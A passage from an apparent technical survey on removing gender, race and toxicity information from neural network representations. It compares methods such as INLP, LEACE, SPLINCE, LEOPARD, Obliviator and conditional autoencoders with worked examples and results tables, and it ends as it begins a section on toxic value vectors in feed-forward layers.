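Karvonen and Marks saw a similar contrast in their hiring experiments. Zeroing the race and gender directions left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, while a midpoint shift worked. They suggest Gemma-3's unusually large activations may explain this. The midpoint shift lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

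Their version does not make the group means exactly equal, however. They divide each coordinate of the mean difference by its standard deviation, which usually changes the vector's direction. Removing the component along the new direction then leaves part of the original difference.

### Repeated projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), developed by Ravfogel and colleagues, uses a trained classifier's direction instead of the mean difference. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats on the result until no linear classifier beats guessing. For an attribute with two groups, each round removes one direction.

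The hiring example shows why one round may not be enough. The best linear classifier ignores experience, so its weight vector **w** = (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the experience direction **u**. Projecting out **w** changes the gap between the group means from (4, 0) to (1.44, 1.92), which is 2.4 units along **u**, so women now look more experienced than men. The second round removes **u**, and every CV ends up at the origin.

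Real representations have many more dimensions, so the damage builds up more slowly. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from the representations of biographies in BERT, a small model from 2018, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Directions learned from data captured more of the gender information than directions chosen by hand. After the researchers removed ten learned directions from GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier could predict gender bias with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after they removed ten directions based on word pairs such as "he" and "she".

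A single projection along the mean difference can replace INLP's repeated projections. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two methods on word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of unrelated words less.

### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, the smallest affine edit that makes the group means equal. For two groups, its formula reduces to

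h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the group means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance of the representations. The edit moves each vector along δ, but it decides how far by measuring along Σ⁻¹δ, the LDA direction from the previous section. An edit that measures along one direction and moves along another is an oblique projection.

In the hiring example, Σ⁻¹δ points along (1, −0.75), so experience doesn't affect the measurement. The experienced woman is at (6, 4), which is (5, 4) relative to the overall mean of (1, 0). Her measurement is 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2, so LEACE moves her two units left to (4, 4). The experienced man measures −2 and moves two units right, from (2, 4) to the same point. This removes the gender difference and keeps the full (3, 4) for experience. If there were three men for every woman, the average man and woman would both move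 to the new overall mean, (0, 0), instead of the midpoint between them, (1, 0).

The guarantee concerns linear predictors, which output a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. If all groups have the same mean representation, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy that most probes minimise. The converse is also true. The first claim holds because, for a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If the means are equal, the prediction at the mean is the same for every group, so always guessing that value does at least as well.

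Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a linear threshold can still beat guessing after a perfect edit. Suppose one group has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 0, 0 and 0. Both means are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. A probe trained with cross-entropy would not find this threshold.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit, and it does not cover nonlinear probes or subgroups. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that the subgroup gap is unavoidable when the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose 80% of the women's CVs and 20% of the men's come from nurses, and the rest from engineers. Let m₁ be the nurses' mean and m₂ the engineers'. If gender had no effect on the mean within either occupation, the women's overall mean would be 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₂ and the men's 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₂. The difference is 0.6(m₁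 − m₂). LEACE makes this difference zero, which is possible only if m₁ = m₂, and then no linear predictor could usefully tell nurses from engineers.

An edit that hides gender overall but keeps a linear signal of occupation must leave gender linearly readable among the nurses, the engineers or both. He and colleagues tested this on image representations from four vision models, with 85 pairs of facial attributes. After LEACE, attributes remained detectable within task groups in all four models. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each task group instead, so an attribute can still be predicted to the extent that it correlates with the task label.

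LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than guessing. In *LEACE*, erasing gender from BERT's vectors for biographies lowered occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the occupation classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158, so giving both sexes the same mean vector did not ensure that the classifier treated them equally.

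To edit several layers, a researcher has to fit LEACE on the first layer and apply it before fitting it on the second, because each edit changes what the next layer receives. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A related method, SAL, which uses orthogonal projection without restoring the mean, raised it to 3.24. Some of that difference may come from not restoring the mean, and some from using an orthogonal rather than an oblique projection.

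### When attribute and content share a direction

In the table, orthogonal projection shortened the experience vector from (3, 4) to (0, 4). In general, if the attribute and content directions have cosine ρ, orthogonal projection leaves 1 − ρ² of the content's squared length. With ρ = 0.6 that is 64%, and with ρ = 0.95 it is about 10%.

This loses length but not necessarily information. The experienced applicants at (0, 4) are still distinct from the average ones at (0, 0), so a retrained classifier can compensate by giving experience more weight. A frozen model's weights are fixed, so it may undervalue experience.

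An oblique projection can keep the content's full length, but it stretches other inputs. Call the projection P, and require P**f** = 0 and P**u** = **u**. The vector **u** − ρ**f** has length √(1 − ρ²), and P maps it to **u**, which has length 1. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, state the resulting bound on the largest stretch:

‖P‖ ≥ 1/√(1 − ρ²).

The bound can be reached. In the hiring example it is 1.25, and P maps (0, 1), which has length 1, to (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25. With ρ = 0.95 the bound is 3.2, so the edit could more than triple random noise in the representation. When ρ is 1 or −1, no linear edit can remove one direction and keep the other.

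A partial edit also has a limit. Suppose an edit may leave up to ε of the attribute direction, change the content direction by up to d, and stretch no vector more than K times. Samanta and colleagues proved that

d + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.95, complete removal and a maximum stretch of 2, the content vector must change by at least 38% of its length.

They tested the extreme case, ρ = −1, on 30 small autoencoders that each compressed 16 features into four numbers. The networks encoded two of the features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. They measured AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. LEACE reduced the AUROC for B from 0.853 to 0.502 but raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

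Training the output layer to stop outputting B gave an AUROC of 0.504 for B without affecting A, but the feature remained in the network. Across 100 such networks, restoring a single constant in the output layer raised the average AUROC for B from 0.505 to 0.815.

### Protecting the task and limiting side effects

LEACE keeps the total change small, but it takes no account of which information a later task needs. If the women in the sample were also more experienced than the men, the mean difference would tilt towards experience, and LEACE would remove some of it. SPLINCE, from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, adds a second condition:

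PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

Here Σ_xz is the covariance between the representation and the attribute, and Σ_xy is the representation's covariance with the task label. The first condition gives LEACE's guarantee, and the second preserves the linear relationship with the task. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the representation least. No such edit exists if the two covariances point in the same direction.

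SPLINCE's extra condition can help when the classifier is regularised, meaning that large weights are penalised, or when the rest of the model is frozen. Holstege and colleagues proved that the condition makes no difference if a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation, because all projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions.

They tested the frozen case on sentences about professions, where the model continues with "he" or "she". The stereotype score was high for "plumber", and the factual score was high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so a value of 1 means no effect.

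| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype's effect, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE. But on both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE made the factual effect over 50% stronger than in the original model, so the model's behaviour changed even though SPLINCE preserved the covariance. These edits were in the last layer, and SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers. The theorem by He and colleagues also applies, so SPLINCE must leave gender readable within at least one task group if gender is associated with the task label.

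When the goal is to steer towards an attribute, a different method limits the damage to other features. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving h to x as

E[(**g**·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀM(x − h),

where **g** ranges over the directions of the other features and M is the average of **gg**ᵀ. Nobody can list all these features, so they estimate M from the model's activations on ordinary text. This makes changes more costly along directions the model uses heavily. If M gives one direction a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, moving two units costs 36 along the first and 4 along the second.

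The COAST method fixes the length of the edited vector and its cosine with the steering direction, then searches for the vector with the lowest measured damage. On Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six general benchmarks. In tests on four open models, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than vector addition at the same steering success, and it slowed the model by 0.9% to 4%.

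Most of that gain probably comes from keeping the vector's length fixed. Slerp, a simpler method, also does this but ignores the other features, rotating the vector straight towards the steering direction. Its average accuracy was within 0.33 points of COAST's on each of the four models. The tests covered only one behaviour, unrelated to toxicity or bias, so the benefit for those attributes is unknown.

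### Why a soft filter removes nothing

Some methods shrink the attribute instead of deleting it. If a filter multiplies the gender coordinate by 0.1, the gap between men and women falls from 4 to 0.4, but a new classifier can recover the original gap by multiplying its weight on that coordinate by ten. The same is true of any invertible linear filter, because a new linear classifier can reverse it.

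A common filter of this kind is the conceptor, C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹, where R is the covariance of the examples that have the attribute and a is adjustable. Applying I − C multiplies the component along a direction with variance λ by 1/(1 + a²λ), which is small when λ is large but never zero.

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) compared this filter with true erasure for seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new linear probes after each edit. The table gives averages on held-out questions.

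| Edit | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| Conceptor filter | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| LEACE | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 | 0.752 |

The filter had no effect on the probes' scores. LEACE lowered them a lot, but not to chance (0.5). Razdan and Balamurugan fitted LEACE on only 120 examples, each a vector of over a thousand numbers, and tested it on different examples, so its guarantee did not apply.

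The version of the formula studied for steering also doubles all differences from the trait's mean after filtering. At the usual setting, filtering and doubling together stretched every direction by a factor of at least 1.66 in all 21 combinations of model and trait, including the trait's main directions, which the method appears to suppress.

### Editing the weights permanently

All the edits so far run every time the model does. A researcher can instead change a layer's weights once. If a layer computes Wa from its input a, replacing W with

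W′ = (I − **ff**ᵀ)W

ensures that its output never has a component along **f**. This adds no computation, but users can't turn the edit off for a single request, and undoing it requires a copy of the original weights. Other layers may also still write the attribute into the representation. The replacement sets this layer's contribution to zero, so it can cause the same problem as orthogonal projection unless the researcher also adds a suitable constant.

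*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) separates toxic directions from those that carry ordinary grammar and meaning, then projects the toxic ones out of the model's weights. For gender bias, *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) edits selected layers of LLaMA without changing its size or speed. Its successor, *Dual Debiasing* (2025), adapts LEACE to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender information. This is similar to SPLINCE, but it edits the weights.

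### Which edit suits which task

Rewriting a text requires an edit towards a chosen style. Erasing the difference between insulting and polite from the customer's complaint leaves the decoder with no information about which style to produce. Affine editing towards the average polite message is a better choice, because a given strength has a similar effect on mild and severe insults. The user can compare the result with the original and reduce the strength if facts are missing.

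Free generation also calls for steering, because a model that cannot distinguish toxic from harmless text might even produce more toxic text, as Singh and colleagues point out. Steering only the representations that look toxic leaves the others unchanged, provided the toxic ones are recognised correctly. If strong steering damages the model's other abilities, Slerp is an easy first remedy, and COAST is worth trying if Slerp is not enough. A weight edit makes sense when the reduction in toxicity should apply to every request.

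A decision that should ignore gender or race requires erasing the attribute, so vector addition and soft filters are unsuitable. If the decision comes from a new classifier trained on the representations, LEACE is a sensible default. Inside a frozen language model, a midpoint shift has worked better so far. It worked on models that zeroing broke, and Marshall and colleagues found in early tests that LEACE often made affine editing worse. SPLINCE is an option at the last layer when the attribute is correlated with qualifications that should still count. With any of these methods, the researcher should compare men and women within each occupation as well as overall.

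## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered from the content

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and most other edits have no guarantee at all. To find out whether an attribute is really gone, a researcher has to try to recover it. A sound test has five steps:

1. Freeze the edit, so that the representations no longer change.
2. Train new probes on the edited representations. A probe that guided the edit does not count, because the edit's purpose was to defeat it.
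3. Use several kinds of probe, from a linear one up to networks with several layers.
4. Pick the most accurate probe on one set of held-out examples, and measure its accuracy on another.
5. Repeat the edit and the probes with different random seeds, and compare the results with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

The fourth step keeps luck from inflating the best probe's score. If ten probes guess at random between two equally common labels on the same 1,000 examples, the best of them will score about 52.4% on average, assuming their errors are independent. Scoring that probe on a separate test set removes the inflation.

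An edit that preserves content can't always lower a probe's accuracy to the majority rate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) sorted prompts from RealToxicityPrompts into 20 topics. The topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. An edit that keeps the topic intact can't bring a good probe's accuracy below 71.4%, so a report should give the accuracy from topic alone as well as the majority rate.

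The attribute can also be recoverable within subgroups even when the overall probe score is low, as He and colleagues proved for LEACE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore trains a separate linear probe within each task class. For the biographies, that would mean training one gender probe on nurses, another on surgeons, and so on for each occupation.

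### Why a failed probe proves little

A probe can fail to learn to predict an attribute even when the information is there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) describe a case in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, where they trained a single network to erase an attribute. Neural probes scored no better than chance on the network's output, but a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares each new example with selected training examples, scored around 80%. When they compressed the output into fewer dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the SVM. They now train three neural probes and seven SVMs with different settings, and report the highest accuracy of the ten.

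They also check the probe's accuracy on its training examples. A flexible probe can usually memorise those even when the labels are random, so if this one cannot, the groups probably overlap closely.

Simai and colleagues found another way a probe can miss information. They edited the final-layer representations of Qwen2.5 7B with Singh and colleagues' method, which matches the groups' means and covariances. New probes predicted toxicity from the edited representations with 71.3% accuracy. The researchers then reversed the edit, which anyone who knows its formula can do, and new probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited representations.

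A representation can fully determine an attribute that no linear probe can recover. For example, suppose the representation has two coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and the attribute is the sign of their product.

| Attribute | Points | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Negative | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

This is the exclusive-or problem. Both groups have the same mean, so LEACE leaves every point unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives each point a probability of 50% and is right half the time. As in the earlier threshold example, a line chosen by hand can do better, getting three of the four points right. A probe that multiplies the two coordinates gets all four right.

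Matching covariances as well as means would rule out this case, because the two coordinates always have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other. But if the attribute is the sign of the product of three coordinates, the covariances are also equal across groups. With a product of n coordinates, every statistic that involves fewer than n of them is the same in both groups. So any fixed set of simple statistics can match across groups while the attribute is still recoverable from the code.

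A neural network can easily undo the two-coordinate code. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The outputs of two such units, ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(−x − y), add up to 2 for both positive points and 0 for both negative ones, so a linear probe on these outputs is always right.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes the same effect in DINOv2, a vision model. The researchers trained it to classify birds in photographs and applied LEACE at the ninth layer to remove information about the background. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98, and within two layers linear probes could detect the background again. The representations of the two kinds of background had the same mean but different covariances, as in the exclusive-or example. The model was still training while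 LEACE was in place, and the paper shows that training can strengthen this kind of nonlinear encoding, so a frozen model might recover less of the background information.

### From debiased word vectors to nonlinear erasure

Researchers first noticed the problem in word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed each neutral word's component along a gender direction, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors and had an algorithm sort their edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit.

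Gonen and Goldberg also trained an SVM on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted their original bias with 88.9% accuracy from the edited vectors and 98.3% from the unedited ones. A second method, GN-GloVe, trains new word vectors that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can delete. This method hid the bias less well, since an SVM could still predict it with 96.5% accuracy after the deletion.

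This happens because removing a single direction barely changes the distances between words. "Nurse" is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV classifier that learned from past decisions to mark down some of these words could extend the penalty to the rest, without using a word such as "she". Some of this clustering reflects ordinary meaning, though, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. Gonen and Goldberg did not separate this from clustering by gender, so their figures do not show how much gender information an edit could remove without losing what the words mean.

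INLP was one response, but it left the nonlinear information largely in place, and kernel methods went further. A kernel measures the similarity between two vectors by, in effect, taking the dot product of much longer lists of features, such as all products of two coordinates. In the exclusive-or example, the longer list contains the product, so linear erasure applied to that list would find the attribute. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applied this idea to gender. The erasure worked reasonably well against probes with the same kernel, but other nonlinear probes could still recover gender, because each kernel has its own list of features. Akbari and colleagues add that a probe can also combine the features on the list nonlinearly.

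Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the groups' whole distributions identical. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r dimensions. It minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD².

The first term keeps P close to a true projection. The second, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarities within and between the groups:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

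where a and a′ come from one group, b and b′ from the other, and k is the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the exclusive-or example, keeping just the first coordinate works, because both groups then have 1 and −1 equally often. Keeping the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 does not, because one group has √2 and −√2 and the other has only 0.

The number of dimensions kept, r, sets the balance between erasure and usefulness. The table compares two versions of LEOPARD with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, on biographies encoded by BERT. Both LEOPARD versions apply a form of LEACE first.

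| Edit | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Majority rate | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD hid gender slightly better than KRaM and kept much more information about occupation. It did less well on a set of tweets where dialect was used as a proxy for race. Its best version left race predictable with 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for the other two methods, and kept less information about sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest that a linear projection must discard many dimensions when the model encodes an attribute nonlinearly. They used standard neural probes from a common software package, and stronger probes might have recovered more information about gender and race.

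Akbari and colleagues used stronger probes and found that earlier methods had left a good deal of information about the attribute. They tested BERT on the biographies and two sets of tweets, one labelled for sentiment and the other for whether the tweet mentioned another user. After the best earlier method was applied, the probes still predicted the attribute more accurately than always guessing its most common value, by 12 to 14 points when BERT was fine-tuned on the task and by 8 to 12 points when it was frozen.

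### The cost of the last few points

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, measures the dependence between the representation and the attribute with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up squared covariances between nonlinear features of the representation and features of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

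Obliviator alternates between two steps. In the first, a small network reduces the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original representation and, if available, the task labels. In the second, the method searches for functions of the network's output that preserve as much content as possible but have no covariance with the attribute. These functions supply the input for the next round. A single network without the repeated steps never erased the attribute completely.

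With this process, Akbari and colleagues brought their probes' accuracy close to the majority rate on all three datasets, and could measure how long each stage took. On frozen BERT representations, reducing gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds. Reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, about two-thirds of the total.

How much content was lost depended heavily on the sample. The next table shows how accurately a classifier could predict the sentiment of tweets at each level of remaining race information. The column headings give the share of happy tweets that were in African American English, which was also the share of sad tweets that were in Standard American English. The representations came from DeepMoji, a small model trained on emoji.

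| Race accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Near-complete erasure reduced sentiment accuracy by less than one point in the balanced sample but by 14.6 points in the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the method's estimate of dependence, which a skewed sample biases. That is probably only part of the reason. If race and sentiment agree 80% of the time, a code that is independent of race in that sample can keep at most 0.4 bits of information about sentiment, however accurate the estimate. The remedy is to balance the sample before erasing, or at least to match it to the population on which the edit will be used.

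Erasure reduced accuracy less in better models. When given occupation labels, Obliviator erased gender from the representations of DeepSeek 7B with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy depends partly on what a particular model has learned, not only on the data.

Obliviator's output may have a different number of coordinates from its input, and then it can't go back into the model. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) avoids this by editing the vector in place. It trains a neural probe and moves each representation in small steps that make the attribute harder to predict, using only directions in which nearby unedited representations vary. Every eight rounds it trains a new probe from scratch, which may find information that the old one missed. In tests on 13 language models and a set of face images,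 the strongest version beat Obliviator when both had the same limit on the loss of other information.

### A code that is independent of the attribute

Simai and colleagues' method for nonlinear erasure, a conditional autoencoder, has an encoder e and a decoder d like the early style-transfer systems, but works on a representation x instead of a sentence. With z = e(x) for the code and c for the attribute label, the training loss has two terms:

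loss = average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, which replaces the discriminator, penalises dependence between the code and the attribute.

Their main theorem assumes that X = f(U, C), where C is the attribute, U is everything else, the two are independent, and no two combinations produce the same X. If the decoder rebuilds X exactly and the code Z is independent of C, then

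I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U),

so the code keeps as much as the earlier bound on perfect erasure allows. A code computed from X and independent of C falls short of H(X|C) by H(X|Z,C), the uncertainty about X that remains once the code and the attribute are known, and exact reconstruction makes that zero. The second equality holds because U is independent of C and, for a given value of C, each U produces a different X.

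The exclusive-or example satisfies all the conditions. The code keeps the first coordinate, and the decoder multiplies it by the attribute to get the second. For (1, −1), the code is 1 and the attribute is −1, so the decoder returns (1, −1). The original point contained two bits, one of which was the attribute, and the code keeps the other.

Simai and colleagues call the result perfect nonlinear guardedness, but the theorem assumes independence from the attribute rather than showing that training produces it. Independence alone is enough to prevent any probe from recovering the attribute. The theorem adds that, given independence, accurate reconstruction preserves as much information as possible.

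The assumption that U and C are independent also affects what the code preserves. In the earlier collection of reviews, the code that recorded only whether each review was typical would meet both conditions, even though it carried no information about the topic. Under the theorem, the code preserves whatever is independent of the attribute, which may not be the content a user wants.

Simai and colleagues tested weaker forms of this problem in a simulation with three content variables, varying how strongly the attribute depended on the first. A neural probe predicted the attribute at near-chance levels at every setting. The code kept the two unrelated variables almost perfectly but lost more of the first as that dependence increased.

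The same decoder can convert a representation from one attribute value to another if the user changes c, but the theory for conversion is weaker. In the exclusive-or example, the code could keep the second coordinate instead of the first. To make the attribute of (1, 1) negative, a code that keeps the first coordinate gives (1, −1), and one that keeps the second gives (−1, 1). Both codes satisfy the conditions on reconstruction and independence. The theorem on conversion rules out this ambiguity by assuming that no relabelling of U leaves its probabilities unchanged. But a continuous U always has such a relabelling, for example moving every value up by 50 percentiles and wrapping around at the top, so the theorem does not apply to real representations, which are continuous. In the simulation, where U was also continuous, conversion still came close to the correct answer.

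### What the trained networks achieved

The table compares the conditional autoencoder with Obliviator on the biographies, at roughly equal levels of gender leakage. The ranges cover Obliviator with and without occupation labels, which the autoencoder never used.

| Representations | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, conditional autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
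| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The conditional autoencoder kept more occupation information on all four models, but it did not fully erase gender. On Llama, the gender probe's accuracy was still about nine points above the majority rate of 53.7%, the share of men in this version of the dataset. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration with five seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off, so an average run would look somewhat worse.

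To check that the result did not depend on one kind of probe, they tried three others on BERT. The table gives each probe's accuracy at predicting gender or race.

| Probe | Biographies (gender) | Mention tweets (race) | Sentiment tweets (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Majority rate | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

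The simplest probe predicts a new example's label from the labels of the most similar training examples. On the mention tweets, it recovered the most information about the attribute, so a larger network is not always a stronger test.

A probe accuracy of only 57.3% on balanced labels can still mean that the attribute is fully recoverable for some people. The same accuracy could come from weak evidence about everyone, or from certainty about 14.6% of people and no information about the rest. A researcher can tell these apart by checking how often the probe is very confident and whether it is right in those cases.

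Simai and colleagues also tested, without a probe, whether the codes were independent of race labels. They calculated the HSIC between the two on held-out tweets, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values chance would produce. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each type of tweet at each sample size. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of the 20 samples of mention tweets and 10 of the 20 samples of sentiment tweets. If the codes were independent of race, the test would detect dependence in about one of 20 samples by chance.

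So the trained codes are not independent of race, and the theorem's premise does not hold for them. The dependence is weak, at least 67 times smaller by HSIC than in the original representations. But anyone with enough labelled codes could detect it, and the theorem does not limit how much a probe trained on them could recover about race.

### Information that is present and information that is used

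Even a strong leak does not show that the model's decisions depend on the attribute. In the hiring example from the previous section, an experienced woman was at (6, 4) and an equally experienced man at (2, 4). If the model scores each CV by its second coordinate alone, both applicants get a score of 4, even though a probe can tell them apart perfectly from the first coordinate.

A researcher can test whether a model uses an attribute by changing it inside the model and measuring the effect on the output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes several versions of this test. One replaces an applicant's gender coordinate with another applicant's and compares the scores. If the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, it stays the same if and only if the weights are at right angles to the gender direction. In other models, a small change may have no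 effect even when a larger one would, so the test needs realistic swaps across many applicants.

The paper's bird experiments show that a model can represent an attribute without using it. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so a model could classify the birds by the background. After ordinary training, DINOv2 was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. The researchers then penalised the model whenever a small change along the background direction would have changed its answer. This and similar penalties raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 93% and 97.7%. Under three of the penalties, the original probe could still identify the background almost perfectly.

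The test for use can also miss a model's reliance on an attribute if training moves that information to a new direction. This happened to the background information when the researchers kept penalising the original direction throughout training. Swapping along the original direction would then have suggested that the model ignored the background, even if it was using the new direction. The researchers therefore had to re-estimate the direction every 100 training steps.

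As with the style codes, leakage matters most when someone will train a new classifier on the representations or when a firm shares them with others. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, because the hiring model that does not use the first coordinate today could start using it after training on past decisions that favoured men.

When the edit comes early in the model, later layers can restore the attribute. They may decode it from a nonlinear pattern, as DINOv2 did, or copy it from tokens that the edit did not touch. Simai and colleagues edited only the final layer of Qwen2.5 7B because attention to unedited tokens partly undid edits at earlier layers. A researcher who edits a middle layer should therefore run new probes both there and at the layer where the model makes its decision.

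A leak may be harmless if the rest of the model is frozen, nobody else receives the representations, and swapping the attribute doesn't change the output.

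## Reducing toxic output

Detoxifying a model's writing depends more on changing what it produces than on erasing toxicity from its representations. To change the output, researchers have looked for the parts of the model that make abusive words likely.

### Where toxic words come from

Most of this work concerns feed-forward networks, which each layer has alongside its attention heads. A feed-forward network adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the representation:

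output = m₁**v**₁ + m₂**v**₂ + …

Training fixes the value vectors **v**ᵢ, while the weights mᵢ depend on the input. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, so researchers can list the words that each vector makes more likely.

In 2024 Andrew Lee and others located toxicity in individual value vectors that pointed in much the same direction as a toxicity probe. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts and makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. According to *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), their main conclusion was that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place and the model learns to bypass them. If the vectors remain, further training or a hostile prompt may bring them back into use.

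Duan and colleagues tested whether switching off the toxic vectors would stop models from producing toxic text. They gave GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3 0.6B 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw out such text. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored the first ten tokens of each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. Switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the average score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

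Their explanation is that other vectors can combine to produce the same effect. Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 0). The value vectors (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) are both almost at right angles to it, so neither looks toxic. With a weight of 5 on each, they add up to (1, 0), which is purely toxic. Deleting only the vectors that point along (1, 0) still allows this combination, while projecting the first coordinate out of every vector prevents it. An apparently harmless vector can also have a toxic effect when its weight is negative, as one in Qwen3 did by promoting swear words.

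However, the experiment does not prove this explanation. GPT-2 Medium has 24 feed-forward networks with 4,096 value vectors each, or 98,304 in total, so the 500 vectors were about half a per cent of them. Many of the rest may be toxic on their own. Whatever the reason, the small drop shows that a short list of vectors is not enough.

### Removing a subspace from the weights

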